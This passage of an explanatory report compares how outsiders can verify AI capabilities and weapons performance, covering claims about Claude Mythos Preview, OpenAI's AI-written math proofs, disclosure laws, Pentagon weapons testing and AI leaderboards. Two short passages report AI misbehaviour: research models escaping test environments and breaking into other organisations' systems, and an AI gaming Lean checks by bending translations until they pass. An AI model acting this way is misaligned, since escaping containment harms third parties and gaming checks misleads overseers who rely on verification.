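Several sceptics showed that other models could find the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* described an experiment by AISLE, a company that uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. AISLE's founder gave eight models the pieces of code from Anthropic's public examples, and all eight recognised the best-known flaw, in the operating system FreeBSD. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier: "You don’t need Mythos to find the vulnerabilities they found."

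AISLE's experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the models received the code that contained the flaw. Spotting a flaw in a short piece of code is much easier than finding it in a large codebase. Still, the experiment shows that recognising such flaws was not a new ability. AISLE could run it only because Anthropic had published its examples.

Another objection concerned the most widely repeated number, that Mythos Preview could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. *Against credulous AI hype* points out that Anthropic ran this test on an imitation of Firefox without some of its critical defences, so the 72% does not measure the chance of breaking into a real browser. The objection weakens the comparison between the two models much less, because both were given the same test.

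Epoch AI treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate abilities, which resolves much of the dispute. It measured exploitation by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The lead looks real, although the intervals overlap a little and some of the scores came from Anthropic's own tests.

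The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and an older model with the same budget might also have found many of these flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, widely used networking software that other AI tools had already examined. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools.

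By June, a careful reader could know that Anthropic had an unreleased model that was months ahead at exploiting flaws and perhaps only modestly ahead at finding them. Nearly all of this fairly detailed picture came from organisations that Anthropic had given access to the model or from examples Anthropic had published.

### Checking the work without the model

Outsiders can sometimes check what a model produced without using the model. For example, the validity of a mathematical proof doesn't depend on who wrote it. OpenAI has published proofs from unreleased models several times, but it warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

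On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on that manuscript. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

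These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but that is not an error rate, because experts had not yet read most of the others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The company says its internal audit found the problems. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted did not endorse the results.

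#### What a machine-checked proof establishes

OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean for about 42% of the main results. Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks that every step of a proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. If Lean accepts a proof, the reader can be almost certain that the formal statement it proves is true, without having to trust the AI that wrote it.

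The remaining doubt is whether the theorem was translated correctly from ordinary mathematical English into Lean. An AI usually does the translation, and Lean can't check that it preserves the meaning. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) cites examples from earlier research. In a Lean version of a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, one estimate used *m* + 5 derivatives where the original had *m* + 4. Lean also treats the greatest lower bound of an empty set of numbers as 0, so an object that doesn't exist can appear well defined.

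An AI may even drift toward such mistakes. If a developer rewards it only when Lean accepts its translation, it will keep adjusting the translation until Lean does, and easier theorems are more likely to be accepted. Asking a second AI to compare the two versions doesn't fully solve this, since both AIs may misread the original in the same way. The earlier research also proved that no computer program can detect every unfaithful translation.

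A mathematician therefore has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, because the statement and its definitions may fill a page while the proof fills hundreds. For the other 58% of the main results, reviewers also have to check the reasoning.

#### What the proofs reveal about the model

A large collection of correct proofs of open problems would be strong evidence that OpenAI had a very capable model, because a company without one could hardly have produced hundreds of them. The manuscripts are also less vulnerable to contamination than a benchmark score, since the solutions could have been copied only if someone had already published them somewhere obscure.

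It is harder to say how capable the model is. If each of the 372 groups of manuscripts answers one of the 4,000 problems, the success rate was about 9%. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI left out solutions it thought minor, or lower, because some published proofs may be wrong. The rate also depends on how hard the problems were. When OpenAI published the ten solutions in August, Willison complained that it had not said how many problems it had tried without success, so the October figure is an improvement.

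OpenAI also said that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of work by its most expensive ChatGPT service. Outsiders can't confirm this. They also can't tell how much a person contributed by choosing the question well or suggesting an approach, because the company did not name the model or publish its prompts.

Outsiders also find it hard to settle who deserves credit for a discovery made with AI. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) then reported that a research group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and said it had shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can show whether the enzymes work as described, but not which ideas came from Claude. The record of what the scientists told the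 model and what it added would be much better evidence of that.

A model's outputs can exaggerate or understate its general ability. Proofs are well suited to outside checking because readers can judge them one at a time. If a firm claimed that an internal model could manage a large software project, it could show the finished software, but outsiders would not know how often the firm's engineers had stepped in.

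### When firms tell outsiders, and when they must

Failures are harder for outsiders to learn about than proofs, because firms want attention for their proofs. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a 2026 editorial in *Science*, Holz discusses cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the firms with reporting this, but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened.

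Outsiders can sometimes detect an incident involving an unreleased model themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could see the break-in, but only OpenAI could connect it to a particular model in a particular test. If Hugging Face had not noticed the attack, it would have depended entirely on OpenAI's honesty to learn of it.

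Firms have voluntarily given access to more outsiders than Holz's remark suggests, including the AI Security Institute and METR, but the firms set the terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers largely control what evaluators test, who does the testing, who pays and what becomes public. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations and would benefit from stronger rules, but METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is a fair example of such control, because METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it.

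The main laws and promises differ in who learns what.

| Rule or promise | What the firm does | Who learns about internal models | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publishes a safety framework and sends the state summaries of the risks from internal use | The state's emergency services office | The framework, and a report when a new model goes on sale |
| RAISE Act (New York), from January 2027 | Makes a plan for risks from internal use and reports on them | State regulators | The plan, but not the confidential reports |
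| EU AI Act and code of practice | Reports on its models to the EU's AI Office, which can demand documents and test a model | The AI Office | Summaries at most |
| SB 315 (Illinois), from 2028 | Undergoes a yearly independent audit of its work on catastrophic risks | The auditors | Nothing from the audit unless someone publishes it |
| SB 813 (California) | Has no duty to undergo an evaluation | Any evaluator the firm chooses to admit | Which evaluators the state has approved |
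| September 2026 pledges | Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work inside their labs | The embedded evaluators | Whatever the evaluators are free to publish |

SB 53 would probably not have given Californian officials much warning about Mythos Preview. Firms send the summaries every three months by default, and Anthropic announced the model after six weeks. Firms must publish a report only when they make a model available to others, so they need not publish one for a model they use only in-house. Maheshwari and colleagues want firms to write a risk report each time they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house. Firms would still send the most sensitive part, about the danger from their own employees, mainly to regulators.

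A firm's voluntary reports can leave the same gap. When Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, the company's latest risk report, apparently published the same day, discussed only weaker models, up to Claude Opus 4.6.

The EU has stronger formal powers, since its officials can demand access to a model and fine a firm that refuses. However, the AI Act mostly applies to models that a firm puts on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that are never released. The EU's code of practice addresses internal use, but signing is voluntary, and Meta declined.

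SB 813, which California enacted in September 2026, lets the state certify organisations as independent evaluators but doesn't require developers to hire one. Certification could still help the public, because readers could check whether an evaluator named in a press release met any standard. A companion law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register by 2029. Among the state laws in the table, only the one in Illinois requires frontier developers to accept an outside auditor. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would go further by requiring an assessment every six months by federally licensed evaluators.

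The September pledges could produce better information than any of these laws, and sooner. Embedded evaluators would have privileges similar to employees' and would see models before release, so they might learn about the next model like Mythos Preview on the day staff started using it. They might also see failed experiments that a firm would never put in a report. But each firm can choose its evaluators and end the arrangement. Anthropic has also worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation business, which gives Accenture a commercial reason to keep Anthropic happy.

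Kalkar and colleagues report that disagreements over publishing evaluators' findings have already begun. If an evaluator can see everything but needs permission to publish, the firm and perhaps the government would learn the results, but customers and rivals would learn little. A useful test will come the first time an embedded evaluator wants to publish a result that could delay a launch.

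## Why are weapons harder to compare than chatbots?

American weapons testing has had something like an embedded evaluator for decades. In 1983 Congress created an independent office inside the Pentagon to judge whether new weapons work, and its staff see test data that no journalist or rival firm could get. The office publishes a long report every year, but outsiders still struggle to say which of two drones is better. Thirty-five years after the 1991 Gulf War, they also disagree about whether an American missile defence system destroyed many Iraqi warheads or almost none.

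### Nobody outside can try the product

Reviewers can test a new chatbot on the day it goes on sale, but they can't buy an armed drone, and they mostly see weapons under conditions the maker chooses. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms maker Anduril, described its Altius drone to Michigan Public (2024) in a showroom, where a visitor can learn what a drone is meant to do but not how often it crashes.

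Unflattering facts about weapons therefore tend to reach the public through leaks. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters investigation carried by TRT World, describes a Navy test off California in which one autonomous boat stalled and another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment. Reuters learned of the accident from videos it had obtained and people familiar with the programme.

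Leaked crash counts are a poor basis for comparing weapons. Reuters' *Drone crashes and severed fingers at a $13bn Silicon Valley military startup* (2026) found that the V-BAT, a drone made by Shield AI, had crashed more than 50 times in 18 months. The company answered that mishaps are common with drones of this kind and that the V-BAT had flown 18,000 hours since 2019. Even if all those hours fell within the same 18 months, the drone would have crashed about once every 360 hours, so the recent rate was probably worse. To compare the V-BAT with rival drones, a buyer would also need their crash rates, and those records are no easier to get.

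Leaks also tend to show failures, since hardly anyone leaks a video of an uneventful flight. Makers publicise their successes, and an outsider who collects both still can't tell how a weapon usually performs.

Secrecy laws also make weapons harder to compare. Governments classify test results partly to keep enemies from learning where a weapon is weak. An officer who publishes a classified hit rate can go to prison, and outsiders can't measure it themselves. An AI firm can keep a benchmark score private, but customers can measure the same thing once the model is on sale.

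### The buyer has something to lose

A government's praise for a weapon is weaker evidence than a customer's praise for a chatbot, because a government that regrets buying a weapon has reasons to keep quiet. It may want enemies to fear the weapon and its own soldiers to trust it, and the officials who chose it may not want to admit a mistake. A law office that is unhappy with its chatbot can complain in public and switch to another.

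Governments don't always praise what they buy, however. Albergotti (2025), in *Anduril CEO*, repeats a report that Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defence, had wondered aloud whether Anduril was "a real company" or made only "toys". The report came from an unnamed person who said they had heard the remark. The Pentagon has still kept buying from Anduril, so outsiders can't tell from a purchase what every senior official thinks of a weapon.

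Governments have a stake in AI too, and so did the American agency CAISI when it tested DeepSeek's models. But those models are open-weight, so a sceptic could download one and run many of the same tests. Someone who doubts a government's account of a missile has no comparable way to check it.

### Few trials, and an enemy who adapts

Suppose a missile hits 8 targets in 10 test shots. Its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so a missile that hit only 6 out of 10 could easily be better. If a chatbot answers 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly, the range is only 77% to 82%. The military can't simply fire a thousand missiles to narrow the range, because a current Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. AI tests can be expensive too, but an outsider with enough money could repeat even ARC Prize's most expensive run of GPT-6 Astra.

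A weapon's results also depend on how the enemy adapts, whereas benchmark questions stay the same after a model learns to answer them. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, hit 70% of its targets when Ukraine first used it but only 6% six weeks later, after the Russians had adapted their jamming. Both figures could be right, but neither would show how the shell would perform against another army.

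Chatbots also face opponents in some uses. People who want a model to break its rules keep inventing new prompts, and a model that attacks a computer network may face staff who notice and respond. The AI Security Institute's simulated network had no such defenders, so its test of Claude Mythos Preview, like a drone test without jamming, doesn't show how well the model would do against opponents who respond.

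### How the Pentagon tests a weapon

An American weapon normally goes through several kinds of test, which often overlap.

| Kind of test | Who runs it | What it is meant to find out | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor test | The maker | Whether the design works | A self-reported score |
| Developmental test | The military's programme office, usually with the maker | Whether the weapon meets its specifications | A customer's rerun with the developer's help |
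| Operational test | A military test agency, with ordinary troops | Whether a typical unit can carry out its mission with it | An outsider's test on realistic work |
| Live-fire test | The military | What damage the weapon does and can survive | An attempt to break a model's safeguards |

The *operational test* matters most to a soldier. The weapon's intended users try it in conditions meant to resemble combat, so the test can reveal that a radio engineers found easy to use confuses a tired corporal. It can also reveal faults that appear only after days of continuous use.

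Congress set up an independent office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), because it thought the Pentagon lacked a clear view of how its weapons performed in realistic conditions. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reports that lawmakers felt they weren't being told enough about the military's most expensive purchases. DOT&E approves the test plans, examines the data and reports to the defence secretary and Congress, but it doesn't usually run the tests. A major programme can't enter full production until the office has reported on its operational test. CBS News calls this a signoff, but the office can't stop the Pentagon from buying a weapon that got a bad report.

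DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives a rare overall picture of testing. In the year to September 2025, the office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4. Some testers used a different version from the one the military was fielding, a complaint critics also made about Meta's Llama 4 scores. Others lacked a realistic test range, had to leave parts of a network out of cyber tests, or relied on simulations that nobody had properly checked.

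DOT&E could judge operational effectiveness, meaning whether a weapon accomplishes its mission in realistic conditions, for only 11 systems. Four (36%) were effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years, 89 of 167 (53%) had been effective. The drop may be due to chance, because if the old rate still held, a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. In 10 of the year's 28 evaluation reports, the office had too little data to make at least one of its main judgements.

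The public report omits a lot. The annual assessment of the missile defence system is classified, and so are the results of some other programmes on the oversight list. Even for an ordinary weapon, the office often says that it performed poorly against certain threats without saying how poorly. The office also judges each weapon against its own mission, so readers can't tell which of two effective missiles is better. AI leaderboards have plenty of faults, but they are meant to rank products against each other.

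### The cuts to the testing office

In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that 106 of the 126 were filled at the time. Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, which cut off the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that had provided much of the office's technical expertise. The number of posts had risen to 45 by September 2025.

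The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). According to Military Times (2026), the auditors found that DOT&E's oversight list had fallen from 265 programmes to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. The cuts don't explain the whole fall, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E had decided that some no longer needed oversight.

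The auditors also looked at the "middle tier" of acquisition, a fast track that lets the military field new systems without many of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E had only 15 of about 110 active fast-track programmes on its list. These programmes fall outside the office's formal mandate, and its staff warned that the armed services could use the fast track to avoid legally required tests. Staff also told GAO that they now covered more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well, and that expertise in electronic warfare had suffered, which is a serious problem because Russian jamming has defeated so many drones.

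GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not report a confirmed case. That is only slightly reassuring, since an office with fewer testers will also document fewer faults. But the warnings came largely from employees whose colleagues had just lost their jobs. The staffing and programme counts are stronger evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion.

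The Pentagon defended the cuts as a way to save money and get weapons to soldiers faster. In his memo, Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and said the changes would save more than $300 million a year, out of a budget that CBS News put at about $377 million. In November 2025 he said that "we mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning that a soldier who waits years for a thoroughly tested weapon is also in danger, because he has to fight with the old one.

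This argument is stronger than his critics usually admit. If jamming can make a shell ineffective within six weeks, a two-year test programme may produce an accurate report on a weapon that no longer works. But that is a reason to test faster, which will be harder for a smaller office. Robert Behler, who ran DOT&E during Trump's first term, doubted that about 30 people could do the work the law requires. Congress told the office to report on how the changes had affected its testing, and by May 2026 the office had missed the deadline.

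### Anduril's drones

Anduril, which Palmer Luckey founded in 2017, shows what an outsider can learn about a weapon while its maker is still improving it. Its drones include the Altius, which can carry a warhead and launch from the ground, an aircraft or a ship, and the Ghost, a small reconnaissance helicopter. In March 2025 Luckey said that Altius drones had "taken out hundreds of millions of dollars worth of Russian targets".

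Outsiders can't check this claim because Luckey gave no list of targets to compare with satellite pictures. Some air-defence batteries cost well over $100 million, so the claim could be true if a few drones hit the right targets. It could also rest on optimistic damage reports.

In November 2025 Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* cited an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that month, in which one Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters also reported that early Ghost drones in Ukraine had struggled with Russian jamming. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* summarises a Wall Street Journal report from the same week that more than a dozen drone boats using Lattice, Anduril's command software, shut down in a May test after failing to follow instructions.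 In August a mechanical problem damaged the engine of the company's unmanned fighter, the Fury, before a planned flight, and an interceptor drone crashed and started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

Anduril replied that failures are a normal and intentional part of testing, and wrote in a blog post that "we do fail … a lot" (quoted in Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*). The company said that more than 200 engineers run thousands of tests a year and that reporters had picked out a handful. It also suspected its competitors of planting the stories, and its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, told Albergotti that the older defence firms would "fight dirty". Competitors may well have helped with the stories, but an Air Force test summary is useful evidence regardless of who passed it on.

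The argument that crashes are part of development is sound for a prototype. A company that never crashed a drone would probably be testing too gently, and AI firms also discard many bad models before they release one. The argument is weaker for the Altius, which Anduril had described as ready for battle and had been sending to Ukraine since 2023. Judging the drone's reliability requires its failure rate, because two crashes in 400 flights would be a good record but two in 10 would be terrible. Reuters could not find out how many Altius flights had failed. Anduril said the drone had flown more than 2,000 hours in tests, demonstrations and deployments, but did not say how those flights had turned out.

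Critics also claimed more than their evidence showed. DroneXL countered Luckey's claim about Russian targets with a Ukrainian minister's statement that 96% of the million drones deployed to the front in 2024 were made in Ukraine. By that figure, Western drones were a small share, but a few hundred could still have destroyed expensive targets. DroneXL also emphasized that on the day of the crashes, the Pentagon announced a purchase of up to $50 million of Altius drones. Officials had presumably agreed to the purchase earlier, so the timing doesn't show that they ignored the results.

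Ukraine could say more than anyone else about how Anduril's drones perform in combat, but its armed forces declined to, telling Reuters that state secrecy laws restrict such information. The British defence ministry, which runs the fund that paid £30 million for another batch of Altius drones, said the Ukrainian navy was satisfied with them. Britain had arranged the purchase, and Ukraine wanted more weapons from its allies, so neither had much reason to complain in public. The statement may be true, but Britain and Ukraine might have said the same about a mediocre drone.

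American soldiers were somewhat franker about the Ghost X, a redesigned model. A video from an Army exercise in Germany in January 2025 showed one spinning out of control and crashing. Anduril blamed a rotor problem, which it said it had fixed. An Army spokesman praised the drone's performance in cold, in heat and at high altitude but said it needed better power management in extreme cold. Anduril's blog said a brigade using the Ghost X had performed "300 percent more effectively" against the opposing force than units without it. That figure means little without a definition of effectiveness.

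#### What happened in 2026

The Air Force has since given outsiders better evidence about Anduril than the company did. Anduril and General Atomics were competing to build drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. GeekWeek's *Katastrofa drona przyszłości. YFQ-42A spadł z nieba tuż po starcie* (2026) reports that the General Atomics prototype crashed just after take-off in California in April 2026. finanzen.at's *Anduril Isn't the Only Private Defense Contractor Building Advanced Air Force Drones* (2026), an investment column, reports that both firms won production contracts anyway. The Air Force had access to both prototypes and far more data than the public, so its decision is reasonable evidence that both drones were good enough to buy, but it doesn't show which was better.

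Militarnyi's *U.S. Air Force Begins Independent Operations of FQ-44A Fury Unmanned Fighter* (2026) reported that the Air Force began flying the Fury itself in September 2026, after Anduril delivered the first aircraft. Its own crews will now find faults the company might not have looked for. They had some practice from an earlier trial by an experimental Air Force unit, described in Defense Daily's *Air Combat Command’s EOU Tests Anduril’s YFQ-44A*. The Air Force called that trial "operator-driven experimentation", which is closer to a customer's pilot project than to a full operational test.

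The Altius has less independent evidence behind it. Militarnyi's *In the U.S., a Black Hawk Helicopter Deployed a Swarm* (2026) reported that a helicopter had launched a group of Altius-700s in August, and that the drones had found targets and exchanged data on their own. Anduril supplied the photographs. A successful demonstration shows that the drones can do this at least once, but it is little evidence of how often they would succeed against an enemy who was jamming them.

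Bad news has also kept coming out. Popa (2026), in *Anduril rocket motor explodes at Mississippi test site*, reported that the company called the explosion routine while insiders described a slipping schedule. Investors don't seem to have minded. Reuters put Anduril's valuation at $30.5 billion in November 2025, and Popa put it at $61 billion eight months later.

### The Patriot missile in 1991

Even combat can settle very little about how well a weapon works, as the American Patriot missile shows. Raytheon built the Patriot to shoot down aircraft, and the Army later modified it to stop short-range ballistic missiles. During the Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Soviet Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and television viewers around the world watched Patriots launch to intercept them.

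The official success rate then fell for more than a year.

| Date | Source | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President George H. W. Bush | Patriots had intercepted 41 of 42 Scuds (98%) |
| Later in 1991 | US Army | About 80% success in Saudi Arabia and 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | US Army | About 70% in Saudi Arabia and 40% in Israel |
| September 1992 | Congressional auditors | Strongest evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9% of engagements |

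The fall was partly a matter of definition. An Army general later told Congress that when Bush said "intercepted", he meant that a Patriot and a Scud had crossed paths. Most listeners had surely assumed that the Patriot had destroyed the Scud. When an AI firm reports a score from its best harness without naming the harness, readers can misunderstand the result in a similar way, but they can at least rerun the test.

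*Data Does Not Exist to Conclusively Say How Well Patriot Performed*, a 1992 report by GAO (then the General Accounting Office), found that 9% of Patriot engagements had the strongest evidence that the missile had destroyed or disabled the warhead. People often quote this figure as the Patriot's true success rate, but that rate could have been higher if Patriots destroyed warheads without leaving good evidence, or lower if some of the evidence was mistaken. The Army claimed much more success overall, but had high confidence in only about a quarter of the engagements.

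Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, tried to settle the matter by studying television news footage of the engagements with his colleague George Lewis. They looked at where each Patriot exploded relative to the Scud and whether the Scud's warhead then exploded on the ground. They saw Patriots bursting well away from their targets and warheads apparently surviving. They concluded the success rate was very low, and Postol told Congress it might even have been zero.

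Raytheon and other critics objected that television cameras were too slow to show whether a Patriot had hit or narrowly missed. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records a missile moving at 2 kilometres a second only once every 67 metres or so, and a Patriot has to explode much closer than that to destroy a warhead. Lewis and Postol answered that many of the misses were far larger than the gap between frames, and that an explosion on the ground shows the warhead survived, however blurred the film is. A panel of scientists convened by the American Physical Society later reviewed the dispute and largely rejected the objections to Lewis and Postol's method. But the footage covered only the engagements that news crews happened to film.

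#### Why the war didn't settle it

The Army hadn't collected the right data. American commanders mostly kept recording equipment off their Patriot batteries because they feared it might shut down a system that was there to defend people.

The Scuds also made the evidence harder to interpret. Iraq had lengthened them to increase their range, and many broke apart as they fell. A viewer could easily mistake the break-up for a hit, and a Patriot could follow a piece of the body while the warhead fell elsewhere. When investigators found an unexploded warhead, they often couldn't tell whether a Patriot had damaged it or it had always been a dud. They also couldn't know where it would have landed if nobody had fired at it.

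One Patriot failure was clear enough to explain. On 25 February 1991 a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that should have stopped it never fired. Its computer had been running for more than 100 hours, and a tiny rounding error in how it counted time had grown to about a third of a second, so the radar looked for the Scud in the wrong place. The designers had expected batteries to move often and run for only a few hours at a time, so the error mattered only when the Army ran one for much longer. An operational test that kept a battery running for a week might have caught it.

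Everyone who held detailed records of the Patriot missile's performance in the 1991 Gulf War had a reason to defend it. The Army wanted money for missile defence, Raytheon wanted orders, and Washington had used the Patriots to reassure Israel and keep it out of the war. Once the critics had taken a public position, they had reputations to protect too. A similar dispute over a chatbot would probably have ended within weeks, because either side could have run the same prompts again, whereas nobody could repeat Iraq's Scud attacks with recorders switched on. Later Patriots use different interceptors, so the 1991 record is weak evidence of how they perform now.

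### Is military AI tested like a chatbot or like a weapon?

Some military AI is a commercial chatbot running on a government network. Outsiders can test the public version and learn something about the military one, such as how well it summarises a long document. They can't tell how the military has changed the prompts, the safeguards or the tools the model may use. A public score is more useful for judging a chatbot that helps a clerk with paperwork than one that helps an officer choose targets.

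Software that controls weapons is much harder to judge from outside than a chatbot. Fortune (2026) reported that Anduril's Lattice software was set to become the backbone of nearly every major American counter-drone programme, but the public cannot open an account and try it. Reuters (2025) reported that an Army memo had called another system, a battlefield communication network Anduril was building with Palantir, "very high risk". Anduril said that early security reviews had found vulnerabilities in a testing environment and that engineers had corrected them within weeks.

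That reply shows that military software, like a chatbot, can be repaired quickly. This is good for soldiers, but it makes test results go out of date sooner. Anduril's spokeswoman said its teams push software updates to users in real time. If a drone passes or fails a test in March and gets new software in April, the March result may no longer apply. AI buyers face the same problem, but they can repeat their own tests right away.

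Testers can also run software thousands of times in simulation, far more cheaply than they can fire missiles. This solves the problem of few trials only if the simulation is realistic. The simulated enemy has to jam, hide and deceive as a real one would, and somebody has to compare the results with physical trials. DOT&E rejected one test plan and one master plan in fiscal 2025 because there weren't enough resources to check the simulations they relied on.

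Testing the software alone also misses faults that arise when it is connected to other equipment. A person with direct knowledge of the Navy's boat accidents partly blamed a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. A simulation that assumed messages would get through might never have shown this problem. Military AI therefore needs something like a weapon's operational test, with the actual boats, radios and crews.

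The Pentagon may be less prepared for this than it used to be. Military Times reports that the 2025 reorganisation eliminated the testing directorate that covered emerging technologies, among other matters, although new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. DOT&E says it wants to use more data from contractors' own tests and to work with industry on building diagnostics into military software. That data would resemble self-reported scores, and the office would need the raw records to check it. But a drone that automatically recorded every flight would provide much better evidence than the Patriots did in 1991, and testers could use the recordings to compare versions and catch failures that crews forgot to report. The public would see those records only if the government chose to release them.

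## Can an observer tell who is ahead from public signals?

There is better evidence for comparing AI firms than for comparing drones, because several independent organisations rank the models on sale. These rankings show fairly well which products are strongest in a given month. To tell which firm is ahead, an observer also needs to know how long such leads last and what each firm is holding back.

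### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI's index puts models from several years on one scale, even though no single benchmark stays difficult for long enough to compare them all. It does this by fitting a curve for each benchmark that links a model's overall score to its likely result on that benchmark.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader from February 2024 to June 2026. A new leader typically stayed on top for about seven weeks, and the longest lead in that period was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

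Many of these changes happened within one company. OpenAI's o1 took first place from its o1-mini, and o3-pro took it from o3. By the scores and dates in Epoch AI's tables, OpenAI had the top model from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, apart from a few weeks in spring 2025 when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead. The seven-week figure alone could therefore make it seem that the lead passed between companies more often than it did.

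Epoch AI counts any higher score as a change of leader, however small the difference. In June 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro kept first place with 161.3 against 161.0 for Claude Fable 5, though the margin of error for each model spanned more than ten points. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) introduced a method that allows more direct comparisons. Using that method, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

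### Converting points into weeks

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, Lee gave its score as 166 and Fable 5.1's as 164. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI's public lead of two points amounted to about 52 days of progress, or 49 days at 15 points a year, another common estimate.

The conversion from points to months depends on the pace of progress. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that pace rose by 90% in April 2024, so the same two points would have equaled about three months before then.

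A firm can easily hold a model back for longer than seven weeks. The firm that trails in public is secretly ahead if its release lag exceeds the leader's by more than the public lead. Suppose Anthropic's lag in September was 105 days, as with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's was 33, the minimum for Astra. If each firm's models were improving at 14 points a year, Anthropic's best internal model would have been about 4.0 points above Fable 5.1, at 168.0, and OpenAI's about 1.3 points above Astra, at 167.3. Anthropic would have been slightly ahead despite trailing on the index.

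But OpenAI may have had Astra for more than three months. If its lag was also 105 days, its internal model would have been at 170 and Anthropic's at 168. Outsiders don't know either firm's lag well enough to choose between these two answers.

An apparent lead can vanish quickly, as one did in November. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart and colleagues reported that it scored 174 against 169 for Astra, whose score Epoch AI had raised since its launch. Five points correspond to about 130 days, so Anthropic seemed to be more than four months ahead. TecAdmin dates the release of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, and that model tied with Fable 5.2 at about 174. OpenAI can't have trained and tested GPT-6.2 Astra in eight days, so it almost certainly had a model about as good as Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

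OpenAI's and Anthropic's public scores are level, so any difference in how long they hold models before release could put one firm ahead. OpenAI's log-perplexity chart doesn't show which one, because Anthropic has published no comparable figures.

These calculations treat progress as smooth, but firms release models in jumps. Fable 5.2 scored higher than the trend predicted. If AI models are now speeding up AI research, progress inside the firms may be faster than 14 points a year, and the same release lag would hide a larger gap. Bogaart and colleagues mention this possibility but note that Fable's score is only one data point.

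### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

Researchers use similar methods to estimate how far open-weight models trail closed ones and how far China trails the United States. The two questions overlap because Chinese firms make most of the strongest open-weight models, but they aren't the same, since some Chinese flagship models, such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, are closed.

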